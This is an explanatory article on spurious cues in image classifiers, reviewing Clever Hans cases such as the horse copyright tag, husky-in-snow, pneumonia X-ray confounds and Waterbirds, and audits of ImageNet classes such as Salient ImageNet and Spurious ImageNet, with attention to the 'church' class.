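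The paper's church example is a single photograph. In the last layer, the named parts were "steeple", "cross" and "roof", with "steeple" the most important. In an earlier layer, the players had used words like "steeple" and "cross" for a region that, as the paper points out, mainly covered sky. The team did not remove anything from the photograph to test whether the label depended on these parts.

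The sky was mislabelled because players had to name what helped them guess, and hardly anyone recognises a church by its sky. The method therefore favours features that people would use themselves, which are mostly core features. It can still find other cues if they are conspicuous enough. For "tench", a freshwater fish, one of the important names was "person", and a TCAV test gave the same result.

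Another limitation is that Imagenette has only ten classes. None is a castle, monastery or mosque, and the others include a fish, a dog breed, a golf ball and a parachute. Almost any sign of a building would pick out the church, so the result is weak evidence of how a network with all 1,000 labels distinguishes churches from similar buildings. In a survey, 165 people rated these explanations more informative than Grad-CAM, by 5.8 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, but they were judging how helpful the explanations seemed and could not check the names against the network.

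### Church, monastery or bell cote

The features that distinguish a church from similar classes depend on which other labels are available. In a study of ImageNet errors, Peychev and colleagues sorted most of the 1,000 classes into groups whose members an untrained person could reasonably confuse. They put "church" with 11 others: altar, bell cote, castle, dome, monastery, mosque, palace, planetarium, stupa, triumphal arch and vault. "Stone wall" is in a different group, with picket fences and honeycombs.

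The researchers drew up these groups by hand, so the list shows which mistakes seemed understandable to them, not how often networks make them. They first excused predictions that matched something else in the picture that had not been labelled. These missing labels accounted for up to 60% of errors under ordinary scoring. Across all human-made things, confusions within a group explained up to half of a model's remaining errors.

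If an error has several possible explanations, the method assigns it to the mildest category. If a network labelled a village church "monastery" because it stands alone on a wooded hill, the method would attribute the error to similar classes and would not record the hill's role. Comparison with human experts suggests that such cases are common. For one model, experts had attributed 32 errors to spurious correlations. The automated method put 8 of these in the same category, attributed 7 to similar classes and left 12 unexplained.

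Sometimes no feature could settle the label, because more than one label is correct. An abbey church belongs to a monastery, so either label can fit a photograph of it. Hagia Sophia in Istanbul was built as a church, is now a mosque, and has a famous dome, so ImageNet's labels for church, mosque and dome could all apply. Even then, a network can raise its accuracy by learning which of the correct labels ImageNet's makers tended to use. Peychev and colleagues see signs of this in the more accurate models, where errors due to missing labels become rarer again. For a chapel with a bell on its roof, the deciding feature could be how much of the photograph the bell fills, which is a property of the picture more than of the building.

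Annotations by people who know church architecture would allow a finer comparison of the features that networks and people use. The WikiChurches dataset, which Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler released in 2021, contains 9,485 photographs of churches from Wikipedia, labelled by architectural style. For 139 churches, it also has 631 boxes around features characteristic of four major styles. None of the three church studies used these boxes. Because the boxes mark features that distinguish one style of church from another, they are more suitable for testing a network that classifies styles than one that tells churches from castles. To test a style classifier, one could cover the marked features, then cover patches of the same size elsewhere on the building, and compare how far the score for the style falls.

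## Single cases in which a classifier relied on the wrong cue

The studies of named parts began with features that a church classifier was expected to use, but classifiers can also rely on unexpected cues. Researchers call these Clever Hans cases, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when their faces were hidden.

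One well-tested case proves that a classifier can rely on the wrong cue, but a collection of striking cases cannot show how often this happens. In several of the most famous cases, nobody added or removed the cue to test its effect, and some of the stories have changed in the retelling.

### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique without a neural network. It describes small patches of a picture with hand-designed measurements, summarises these for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and applies a linear classifier to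 the summaries. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

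Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These results are direct evidence that the classifier used the tag. But the tag cannot explain how it recognised horses in the four fifths of the horse photographs that had no tag. Many of those came from riding competitions, and the heat maps suggest that the classifier also used the hurdles.

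The deep network ignored the tag, although this story is often told as if a deep network had relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the two systems differed. The Fisher vector classifier has separate numbers for each part of the picture, so it can easily learn a mark that always appears near the same corner. The network had already learned about horse-like animals from ImageNet's larger and more varied collection of images.

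The network relied on a different wrong cue. It accepted only square pictures, so a program had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". People who inspected heat maps for all 20 classes missed this. The team found it with SpRAy, a method that sorts a class's heat maps into groups of similar ones. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This case is more relevant to convolutional networks than the horse case.

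### The husky in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made the husky and wolf classifier bad to test whether people would notice its fault with the help of LIME. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, on the values of an early layer of Google's Inception network. Those values probably contained little information about the animals' shapes.

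On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues did not edit any of these photographs. The evidence that the classifier used the snow is the pattern of its answers, the LIME maps and how they chose the training photographs. Together these are convincing, but they don't show whether the cue was snow itself or any pale area low in the picture.

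The experiment tested how people judged the classifier. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of its answers, two of which were wrong: a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing the LIME maps for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Some of this change may have come from seeing the same ten pictures twice, since no group looked twice without the maps.

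Later papers have used the example as if it were a discovery. Lapuschkin and colleagues list it among cases in which a model had learned from an artefact. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) cites it to support the claim that object recognition models can rely on the background. The claim is true of this classifier, but neither paper mentions that its makers built in the fault deliberately. The example shows that a classifier will use snow if snow separates the training photographs perfectly, but it is not evidence that classifiers trained on ordinary collections do the same.

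### Cows on the beach

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with a figure showing three photographs of cows, each with the five labels to which a commercial tagging service gave the highest confidence. For cows in a pasture, the top label was "cow", at 0.99. For a beach photograph, the five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another seaside photograph, the label closest to "cow" was "mammal".

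This is a weak illustration because the three photographs differ in much more than the background, and they don't show the same cow in a pasture and on a beach. The fifth label for the first beach photograph had a confidence of 0.97, so "cow" could have scored just below that and been left off the list.

The paper's experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Beery and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on 13,553 pictures from ten places in the American Southwest to identify 15 kinds of animal. They tested it on pictures taken at the same places on other days and on pictures from nine new places.

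| Wrong labels | Same places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Pictures cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at the new places. Cropping the pictures reduced errors everywhere, but the error rate at new places was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones. If the wider background alone had caused the extra errors, cropping should have closed most of that relative gap. However, a cropped picture still contains some background, and lighting and camera angle also vary from place to place. *WildIng* (2026), which tests a newer recognition method on the same collection, lists motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and extreme close-ups among its difficulties. The camera-trap results are therefore good evidence that recognition suffers in unfamiliar places, but they do not identify the cue responsible.

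### Pneumonia detectors that could name the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore predict the label fairly well from that alone.

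A DenseNet-121 trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together was tested on pairs of new X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. When the test X-rays came from both systems, the network scored the one with pneumonia higher in 93.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so in only 80.5% of pairs from Mount Sinai alone, 73.3% from the NIH alone, and 81.5% from Indiana.

The score on the combined data can be higher than the score at either hospital because it also compares X-rays from different hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the pairs compared, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that used only the hospital's name scored 0.861.

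To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rate in each system varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Test on the same two systems | Test on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
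| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the networks did on their own test set, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. If the networks had judged only the lungs, the division should have made little difference. The fall in the Indiana column is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the rows' confidence intervals overlap.

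In the preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech and colleagues describe a network they trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Accounts of the study often feature a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The preprint's heat maps of the token come from this hospital network, which was separate from any pneumonia detector. The network did not need the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

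Another network identified whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers had to look through the images themselves to notice that the emergency department's machines stored X-rays with black and white reversed.

Zech and colleagues changed the training data but not the X-rays, so their study shows that detectors can use which hospital an X-ray came from, but not which marks in the image they respond to. A follow-up, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), tested one possible cue, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A classifier trained to ignore this direction did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. This suggests that standard classifiers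 use the direction, although such training may also help in other ways.

### Waterbirds: a cue built into the data

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset, Waterbirds, in which the cue was known in advance, unlike the cues in the X-rays. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land. The smallest of the four combinations, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so a network could get all of them wrong and still be right on 98.8% of the training set.

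Sagawa and colleagues therefore reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the network handles worst. They also compared ordinary training with a method called group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation:

```
ordinary training:  minimise the average loss over all pictures
group DRO:          minimise the largest of the four groups' average losses
```

All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s, and the figures are for test pictures.

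| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Under standard settings, networks trained with either ordinary training or group DRO labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so group DRO had hardly any loss left to reduce in the worst group. Early stopping kept the networks from fitting every picture, and ordinary training then led to many more errors in the rare group than group DRO did. The two early-stopped networks differed by less than one percentage point in average accuracy but by 79 points in worst-group accuracy.

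Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. For a rerun of ordinary training, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average of 98.1% when the four groups are weighted as in the training set and 88.1% when they count equally, with 70.7% for the worst group. The weighting matters when comparing papers because, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out, the test set has a different balance of groups from the training set.

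A low worst-group score is strong evidence that a network uses the background, because that is what the dataset's makers varied. But the groups also contain different birds, which can affect the score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group, and the worst-group accuracy of most training methods dropped noticeably. It dropped by about 35% for one method that had done very well on the original version. Pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds and comparing the scores would separate the effect of the background from that of the bird.

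Waterbirds shows what networks do when the background predicts the label as well as it does in that dataset. The gap between 97.3% and 60.0% does not show how well backgrounds predict "church" in ImageNet or Places.

### Two accurate glasses detectors

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (January 2026), Chen, Weissl and Stocco examined two networks that classify whether a person in a portrait is wearing glasses. A ResNet-50 was right 99.70% of the time and a vision transformer 99.17%, so accuracy alone gives little reason to expect them to differ.

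The method uses an image generator called StyleGAN, which produces an artificial face from thousands of internal values, many of which control a recognisable property, such as the height of the eyebrows. A program finds the values to which the classifier's score is most sensitive, changes them one at a time and runs the classifier on each new face. A change counts as influential if it lowers the score by more than 40%. A vision-language model then compares the original and altered faces and classifies the change as affecting either the glasses or something irrelevant.

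Chen and colleagues started from 88 random faces and counted only values that mattered for more than one face. They found 415 influential changes for the ResNet-50 and 168 for the transformer. About 21% of the ResNet-50's changes and 67% of the transformer's were irrelevant to glasses. The ResNet-50 responded to irrelevant features such as eyebrow height and clothing, and the transformer to the width of the face and the lighting.

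This is better evidence than most of the famous cases provide, because the team altered the features and measured the effect on the score. The exact percentages are less reliable because the generator cannot fully separate one feature from another. A change to the eyebrows, for example, may also alter the rims of the glasses. For the transformer, the paper lists 39 relevant and 56 irrelevant values out of only 60 selected, so many seem to have counted as both, which may be a sign of this problem. A 40% drop in the score also does not necessarily change the label.

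The comparison also does not show that transformers are more prone to such cues. Chen and colleagues trained all of the ResNet-50 on the portraits but only the last layers of the transformer, and they suggest that this limited how well the transformer could adapt to the task.

They also tried SpRAy, the method that had been used to find the blue borders. It was little help here because the heat maps highlighted the area around the glasses, and the classifier could have been using either the glasses or the eyebrows just above them. The copyright tag had been easier to spot because it was in a corner, away from the horse.

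### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Published cases are a poor guide to how often classifiers rely on the wrong cue, and could make the problem look either more or less common than it is. Striking failures are probably over-represented, because a classifier that uses the right cue is less interesting to publish. Other failures stay hidden because nobody has thought of the cue. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the copyright tags went unnoticed for almost a decade in a collection that many researchers used. The husky classifier and Waterbirds cannot be used to estimate the rate, because researchers put the cue there themselves.

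If a church classifier were found to rely on a tourist board's logo, that would show that a network trained on the same photographs can learn this cue, but a network trained on other photographs might never have seen the logo. To estimate how common spurious cues are, researchers need to apply the same test to every class on a fixed list, as in the audits of ImageNet classifiers.

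## Audits of ImageNet classifiers for spurious cues

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in the layer before the class scores, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so auditing every class would mean checking about two million pairs of unit and class for spurious cues. Researchers can't inspect them all. They have to narrow the search first, and they miss any cue they exclude at this stage.

### Five units per class

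Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, narrowed the search to five units per class. They took the units from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because units in such networks more often respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they ranked the units by their average contribution to the class score:

```
importance of unit k for class c =
    w_k,c × average value of unit k over the photographs the network labels c
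```

In the two-map network of the first section, the averages for the example photograph were 1 for "tower" and 1.5 for "stone wall". If these were typical of the photographs labelled "church", the tower unit's importance would be 2 × 1 = 2 and the stone-wall unit's would be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each of the selected units. They saw a description of the class, the five photographs that activated the unit most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to make it respond more strongly. The workers said whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose the main object, the feature counted as core; otherwise, it counted as spurious.

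In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog is still recognisable without them. A steeple would be spurious for "church" by the same rule. The final version of the question to workers asked whether the feature was part of the object.

The first study covered 232 classes, chosen because two networks had been unusually accurate or inaccurate on them. Workers marked 160 of the 1,160 unit-class pairs as spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) added the other 768 classes. In total, 630 of the 5,000 pairs (12.6%) were spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious pair. For 15 classes, including space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, workers marked all five units as spurious.

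The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. One that probably responds to mountains was core for valley and volcano but spurious for ski, marmot and Alpine ibex. A spurious feature can also be good evidence that an object is present. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick whose flame, which isn't part of the matchstick, is so bright that it hides the stick.

Once people have marked which units are spurious for a class, a program can sort the photographs in that class by how strongly those units respond. This is called a spuriosity ranking. If a tree unit were spurious for "church", the ranking would run from churches among trees to churches without trees. Researchers can then compare accuracy at the two ends without collecting new photographs. However, churches without trees may also be more urban, or photographed from closer up, so the trees might not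 be the cause of a difference in accuracy.

### Noise on the cue and noise on the object

The workers' answers describe units in one adversarially trained network. To test whether ordinary networks depend on the same parts of the photographs, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of a class in which a unit responded most and added random noise where it responded:

```
altered photograph = photograph + σ × noise × map
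```

The map is close to 1 where the unit responds strongly and close to 0 where it doesn't, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They preferred noise to black patches because networks have not been trained on photographs with black holes in them. With σ at 0.25, people can still see what the picture shows. These are some of the results for a standard ResNet-50:

| Class | Cue covered with noise | Drop in accuracy, percentage points |
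|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Other keys | 46.2 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 41.5 |
| Plate | Food | 32.3 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.5 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.5 |

The most extreme example is the class "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to either of its two spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any of its three core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

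Differences this large are good evidence that the network uses the duck's surroundings. They are weaker evidence of exactly what it uses there, because the map shows where a late unit responds, and the unit's receptive field may extend well beyond that area. The noise could also affect the results by adding a new texture while it hides the old one. Larger regions receive more noise in total, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the amounts of noise roughly equal.

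Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, 34 had at least one spurious feature whose drop was at least 20 points larger than that of some core feature. This criterion is lenient, because a class can meet it even if another core feature matters more than the spurious feature.

Averaged over classes, four convolutional networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious features as from noise on core ones. Singla and Feizi find this unsurprising, because ordinary training does not separate the two. But the effect varied widely between classes. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 100% for both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". When the noise on their spurious features was eight times as strong as usual, accuracy was still about 40% for triumphal arches but almost 0% for ostriches. Triumphal arch is one of the classes that Peychev and colleagues grouped with church, so a building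 can keep its label in many photographs even when its surroundings are badly degraded.

In the extended study, Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks and found that those with the same accuracy could differ greatly in how robust they were to noise outside the core features. They also found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, and that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to them.

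*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) compared the effect of corrupting the object with that of corrupting the background. In that study too, adversarial training shifted ResNets' sensitivity towards the background. The network that supplied the audit's units was adversarially trained, so it may have given the workers more background units than an ordinary ResNet-50 would have. This is one reason the noise tests on ordinary networks matter more than the count of 630.

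Moayeri also found that transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger. The ranking of transformers and convolutional networks may therefore depend on the noise level.

### Neural PCA

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) argue that noise tests don't show whether a cue can produce the label when the object is absent. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can do this. To find such features, they looked at how photographs within a class differ, since a cue often appears in only some of them. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%.

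Their method is based on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. The first step is to multiply each unit's value by its weight for the class. Apart from a constant, these products add up to the class score. Suppose a network has three units, which respond to steeples, leaves and trunks, and that four church photographs give the following products:

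| | Steeple | Leaves | Trunks | Church score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two photographs with trees | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Each of two photographs without trees | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

The program then subtracts the average from each photograph. This leaves (0, 0.8, 0.6) for the photographs with trees and (0, −0.8, −0.6) for the others. The direction of greatest variation, scaled to length 1, is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The values for leaves and trunks rise and fall together, so PCA combines them into one component, which a person might call "trees". With more varied photographs, PCA would find further directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones.

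The last step turns the component back into a share of the class score:

```
contribution = (sum of the direction's entries) × (photograph's position along it)
```

The entries add up to 1.4. The photographs with trees are at position 1 and the others at −1, so the component adds 1.4 to each score in the first pair and subtracts 1.4 from each in the second. Adding the average score of 3.4 gives the original scores, 4.8 and 2.

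PCA gives no component for the steeple in this example, even though the steeple contributes the most, because its contribution is the same in all four photographs. PCA would also miss a spurious cue that was equally strong in every church photograph. Singla and Feizi's ranking, which uses averages, would put the steeple first and list leaves and trunks separately. Few features are perfectly constant in real photographs, but PCA still favours cues whose contributions vary from one photograph to another.

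To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start with a plain grey picture and change it slightly to increase the component's contribution. With an ordinary network, this would produce meaningless noise, so they too used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. One of the pictures for "hummingbird" showed a feeder and no bird. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to that class most confidently.

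A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated picture, the five training photographs with the highest contributions, and Grad-CAM maps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the maps mostly missed the object. This took about 45 seconds per class. A second person checked the results, and the two dropped every component they disagreed on, leaving 322 spurious components in 230 classes.

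### Photographs that contain only the cue

The team then looked for real photographs, rather than generated pictures, in OpenImages, a collection of 9 million. A program sorted them by the component's contribution, and people searched the top of the list for photographs that showed the cue but not the object. In the strict version of the check, four networks all had to label the photograph as the missing object. These were the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and three ordinary convolutional networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B).

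The team found that all four networks labelled some photographs of feeders "hummingbird", some of graffiti "freight car", and some of eucalyptus and other plants "koala", though none of the photographs contained the labelled object. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks labelled these "hummingbird" too, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet label. This is some of the strongest evidence in the field that classifiers use spurious cues, because the photographs were unaltered and the labels must have come from something other than the missing object.

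Neuhaus and colleagues relaxed the condition for their benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, requiring only two of the four networks to give the wrong label. The benchmark contains 100 cues from 100 classes, with 75 photographs per cue, and two people confirmed that none of the photographs showed the object. A network's score for a class is the chance that it assigns the class a higher probability for a random ImageNet test photograph of the object than for a random photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cue should score close to 1.

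| Network | Training photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average score over 100 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
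| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

Training first on ImageNet-21k, the full collection of about 21,000 categories, raised the scores of both ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B. This is probably because some of the cues, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, have their own labels there, so the network has to learn to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird and can't treat one as a sign of the other.

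Transformers show no general disadvantage in these scores, unlike in the noise tests. The two studies measured different things, since a network may lose accuracy when an object's surroundings become noisy without mistaking those surroundings for the object. Differences between convolutional designs are also hard to interpret. The benchmark's photographs were chosen because particular networks failed on them, and ConvNeXt-L is a larger version of one of those networks, so its low score may partly reflect the selection.

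To check that the problem did not depend on this selection, the team collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side houses and American flags without using any network to choose them. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of the bird feeders "hummingbird", eight of the houses "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". The sample is small and the network is the weakest in the table, but the errors clearly also occur in pictures that were not chosen to produce them.

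A classifier can also score high and still rely on a spurious cue, because the score only compares probabilities. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both collections scored 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, but it assigned that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting and no quill. Its score was high because it was a little more confident in the label when a quill was present.

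Neuhaus and colleagues also subtracted each spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever it raised the score, without retraining the network. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 improved from 0.630 to 0.763 and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet. This form of ablation confirms that the components affect the labels. The gains were smaller when they transferred the method to other networks. ConvNeXt-L, for instance, improved from 0.803 to 0.819.

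### Why the two audits disagree

The earlier audit had found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. Several of the 46 are buildings or other structures. Neuhaus and colleagues recorded trees as a harmful cue for "barn", and sky and clouds for "obelisk", which is a reason for caution about churches too.

One reason for the gap is that a class's five most important units can be near-duplicates. For "badger", three of the five had the same five top photographs, so the workers in effect judged one feature three times. For "groom", four units had very similar photographs, but workers marked three as spurious and one as core, mostly by three votes to two. Neuhaus and colleagues applied PCA to the same network and found more varied features, including hands for "king snake" and trees or bushes for "groom".

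The earlier audit still counted more spurious features, 630 to 322, because its standard was lower. Workers only had to agree that a unit focused on something other than the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues also required signs that the cue alone could produce the label. Suppose trees raise the probability of "church" from 50% to 90% when a steeple is in view, but the network never gives that label to a photograph of trees alone. The first audit might well record this use of trees, but the second would not count it as harmful.

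Neither procedure is likely to find a cue that isn't in a particular part of the image. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals that heat maps and altered photographs cannot show. For example, if overcast light made a network more likely to classify a photograph as a church, a worker looking at a highlighted patch of roof would have no reason to suspect the light.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

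Vision transformers offer a cleaner way to remove part of a photograph. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used a design that divides a picture into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. Such a network can process any number of patches, so the team could leave one out and did not have to fill the hole. They removed each patch in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct label fell. Then they compared patches inside and outside the box that people had drawn around the object for ImageNet:

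```
score = largest fall from removing a patch outside the box
        ---------------------------------------------------
        largest fall from removing a patch inside the box
```

If removing a patch of the steeple lowers the probability of "church" by 0.04, and removing a patch outside the box lowers it by at most 0.01, the score is 0.25. A score above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box. Because the score is a ratio, it does not show how large the effects are. If the largest falls are 0.002 outside the box and 0.001 inside, the score is 2, although removing either patch barely changes the probability.

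Kang and colleagues tested three networks with the same design on ImageNet's validation photographs. One was trained only on labelled photographs, while the other two were first trained on unlabelled ones, one with a method called DINO and the other with MAE. The study excluded 11,221 validation photographs in which the box covered more than 160 of the 196 patches. On the 26,317 photographs that all three networks labelled correctly, the average score was 0.64 for the network trained only on labelled photographs, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Training made a large difference, as it did for the ResNet-50s in the previous studies.

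The paper concludes that correctly classified photographs generally involve less reliance on features outside the box. Its own figures support this for small objects but not always for large ones. These are the averages for the network trained only with labels:

| Patches covered by the box | All three networks correct | At least one network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 1.63 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
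| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The difference also reverses for MAE with the larger boxes, but not for DINO. Churches often fill much of the photograph, so the result for small objects may not apply to them.

Among the correctly labelled photographs, the three classes with the highest scores for every network were space bar, puck and ping-pong ball. These objects are tiny in most pictures. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred photographs with high scores and attributed the scores to very small objects, inaccurate boxes, other things that often accompany the object, and classes that look almost the same. In some photographs, the influential patches lay on a watermark. The researchers acknowledge that a high score shows reliance on something outside the box, which need not be a spurious cue.

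A low score is also ambiguous, particularly for churches. A box around a steeple and nave also contains a lot of sky on either side of the steeple and any trees in front of the walls. If the network relied on that sky, the score would include it as part of the church. When the team replaced boxes with exact outlines for some of the photographs, most scores changed by less than 0.05, but they changed more for objects that fill little of their box. Removing one patch at a time can also miss cues that substitute for one another, as happened when one tower of a two-towered church was covered.

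### What the audits recorded for church

Church is one of the 1,000 classes in the extended version of Salient ImageNet, so workers have judged five units for it. The Salient ImageNet website has a record for each of the 5,000 pairs of unit and class, including the five for church. Each record includes the top photographs, the heat maps and the workers' answers. For altar, a class easily confused with church, Salient ImageNet lists the second most important feature as core.

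For a typical ImageNet class, there is about a 36% chance that at least one of the five units is spurious. The "church" class may not be typical, because it includes both the outside and the inside of the building. A worker judging a unit that responds to pews could reasonably count them as part of the church or as separate objects. Even if workers had marked all five units as core, that would be only weak reassurance, because the same audit found nothing wrong with "barn" or "obelisk".

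Church is not among the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, but it may still have a harmful cue, because the benchmark includes fewer than half of the 230 classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues found one. The closest examples are trees for "barn" and the sky for "obelisk". Similar cues for "church" are plausible, since a barn is a building that often stands in the countryside and an obelisk is a tall, pointed structure that people usually photograph against the sky. In the 2025 study, church is not among the ten classes with the highest scores for any of the three networks, whether or not they labelled the photographs correctly.

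In another experiment, Neuhaus and colleagues used an image generator to add cues to existing photographs. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled one picture "stone wall" with a probability of 93%. After the generator added graffiti, the classifier labelled the picture "freight car" with a probability of 95%. The team also steered the generator directly towards a higher probability of "freight car", so the graffiti may not have been the only change that mattered. But they saw no parts of a freight car in the altered pictures.

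Researchers could apply the strict check to the "church" class with existing methods. They could collect photographs of yew trees, graveyards and village greens with no church in view, and count how many a network labels "church". They would have to choose the photographs before running any network to avoid the benchmark's selection problem.

### When accuracy is lower in one part of the world

Researchers can also compare a network's accuracy on photographs from different regions. Suppose it recognises 90% of churches in England but only 60% in Ethiopia. This would show that the network is less reliable in Ethiopia, but not that it uses a spurious cue.

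The network may simply recognise too narrow a range of churches. The best known of the medieval rock-cut churches at Lalibela in Ethiopia stands in a pit, with its roof at ground level and no steeple. A network that relied entirely on steeples would fail to recognise it, even though a steeple is a core feature. ImageNet's organisers searched for photographs in only five languages, so the dataset may well over-represent the kinds of church common where people speak those languages. The remedy would be to train on a wider range of churches.

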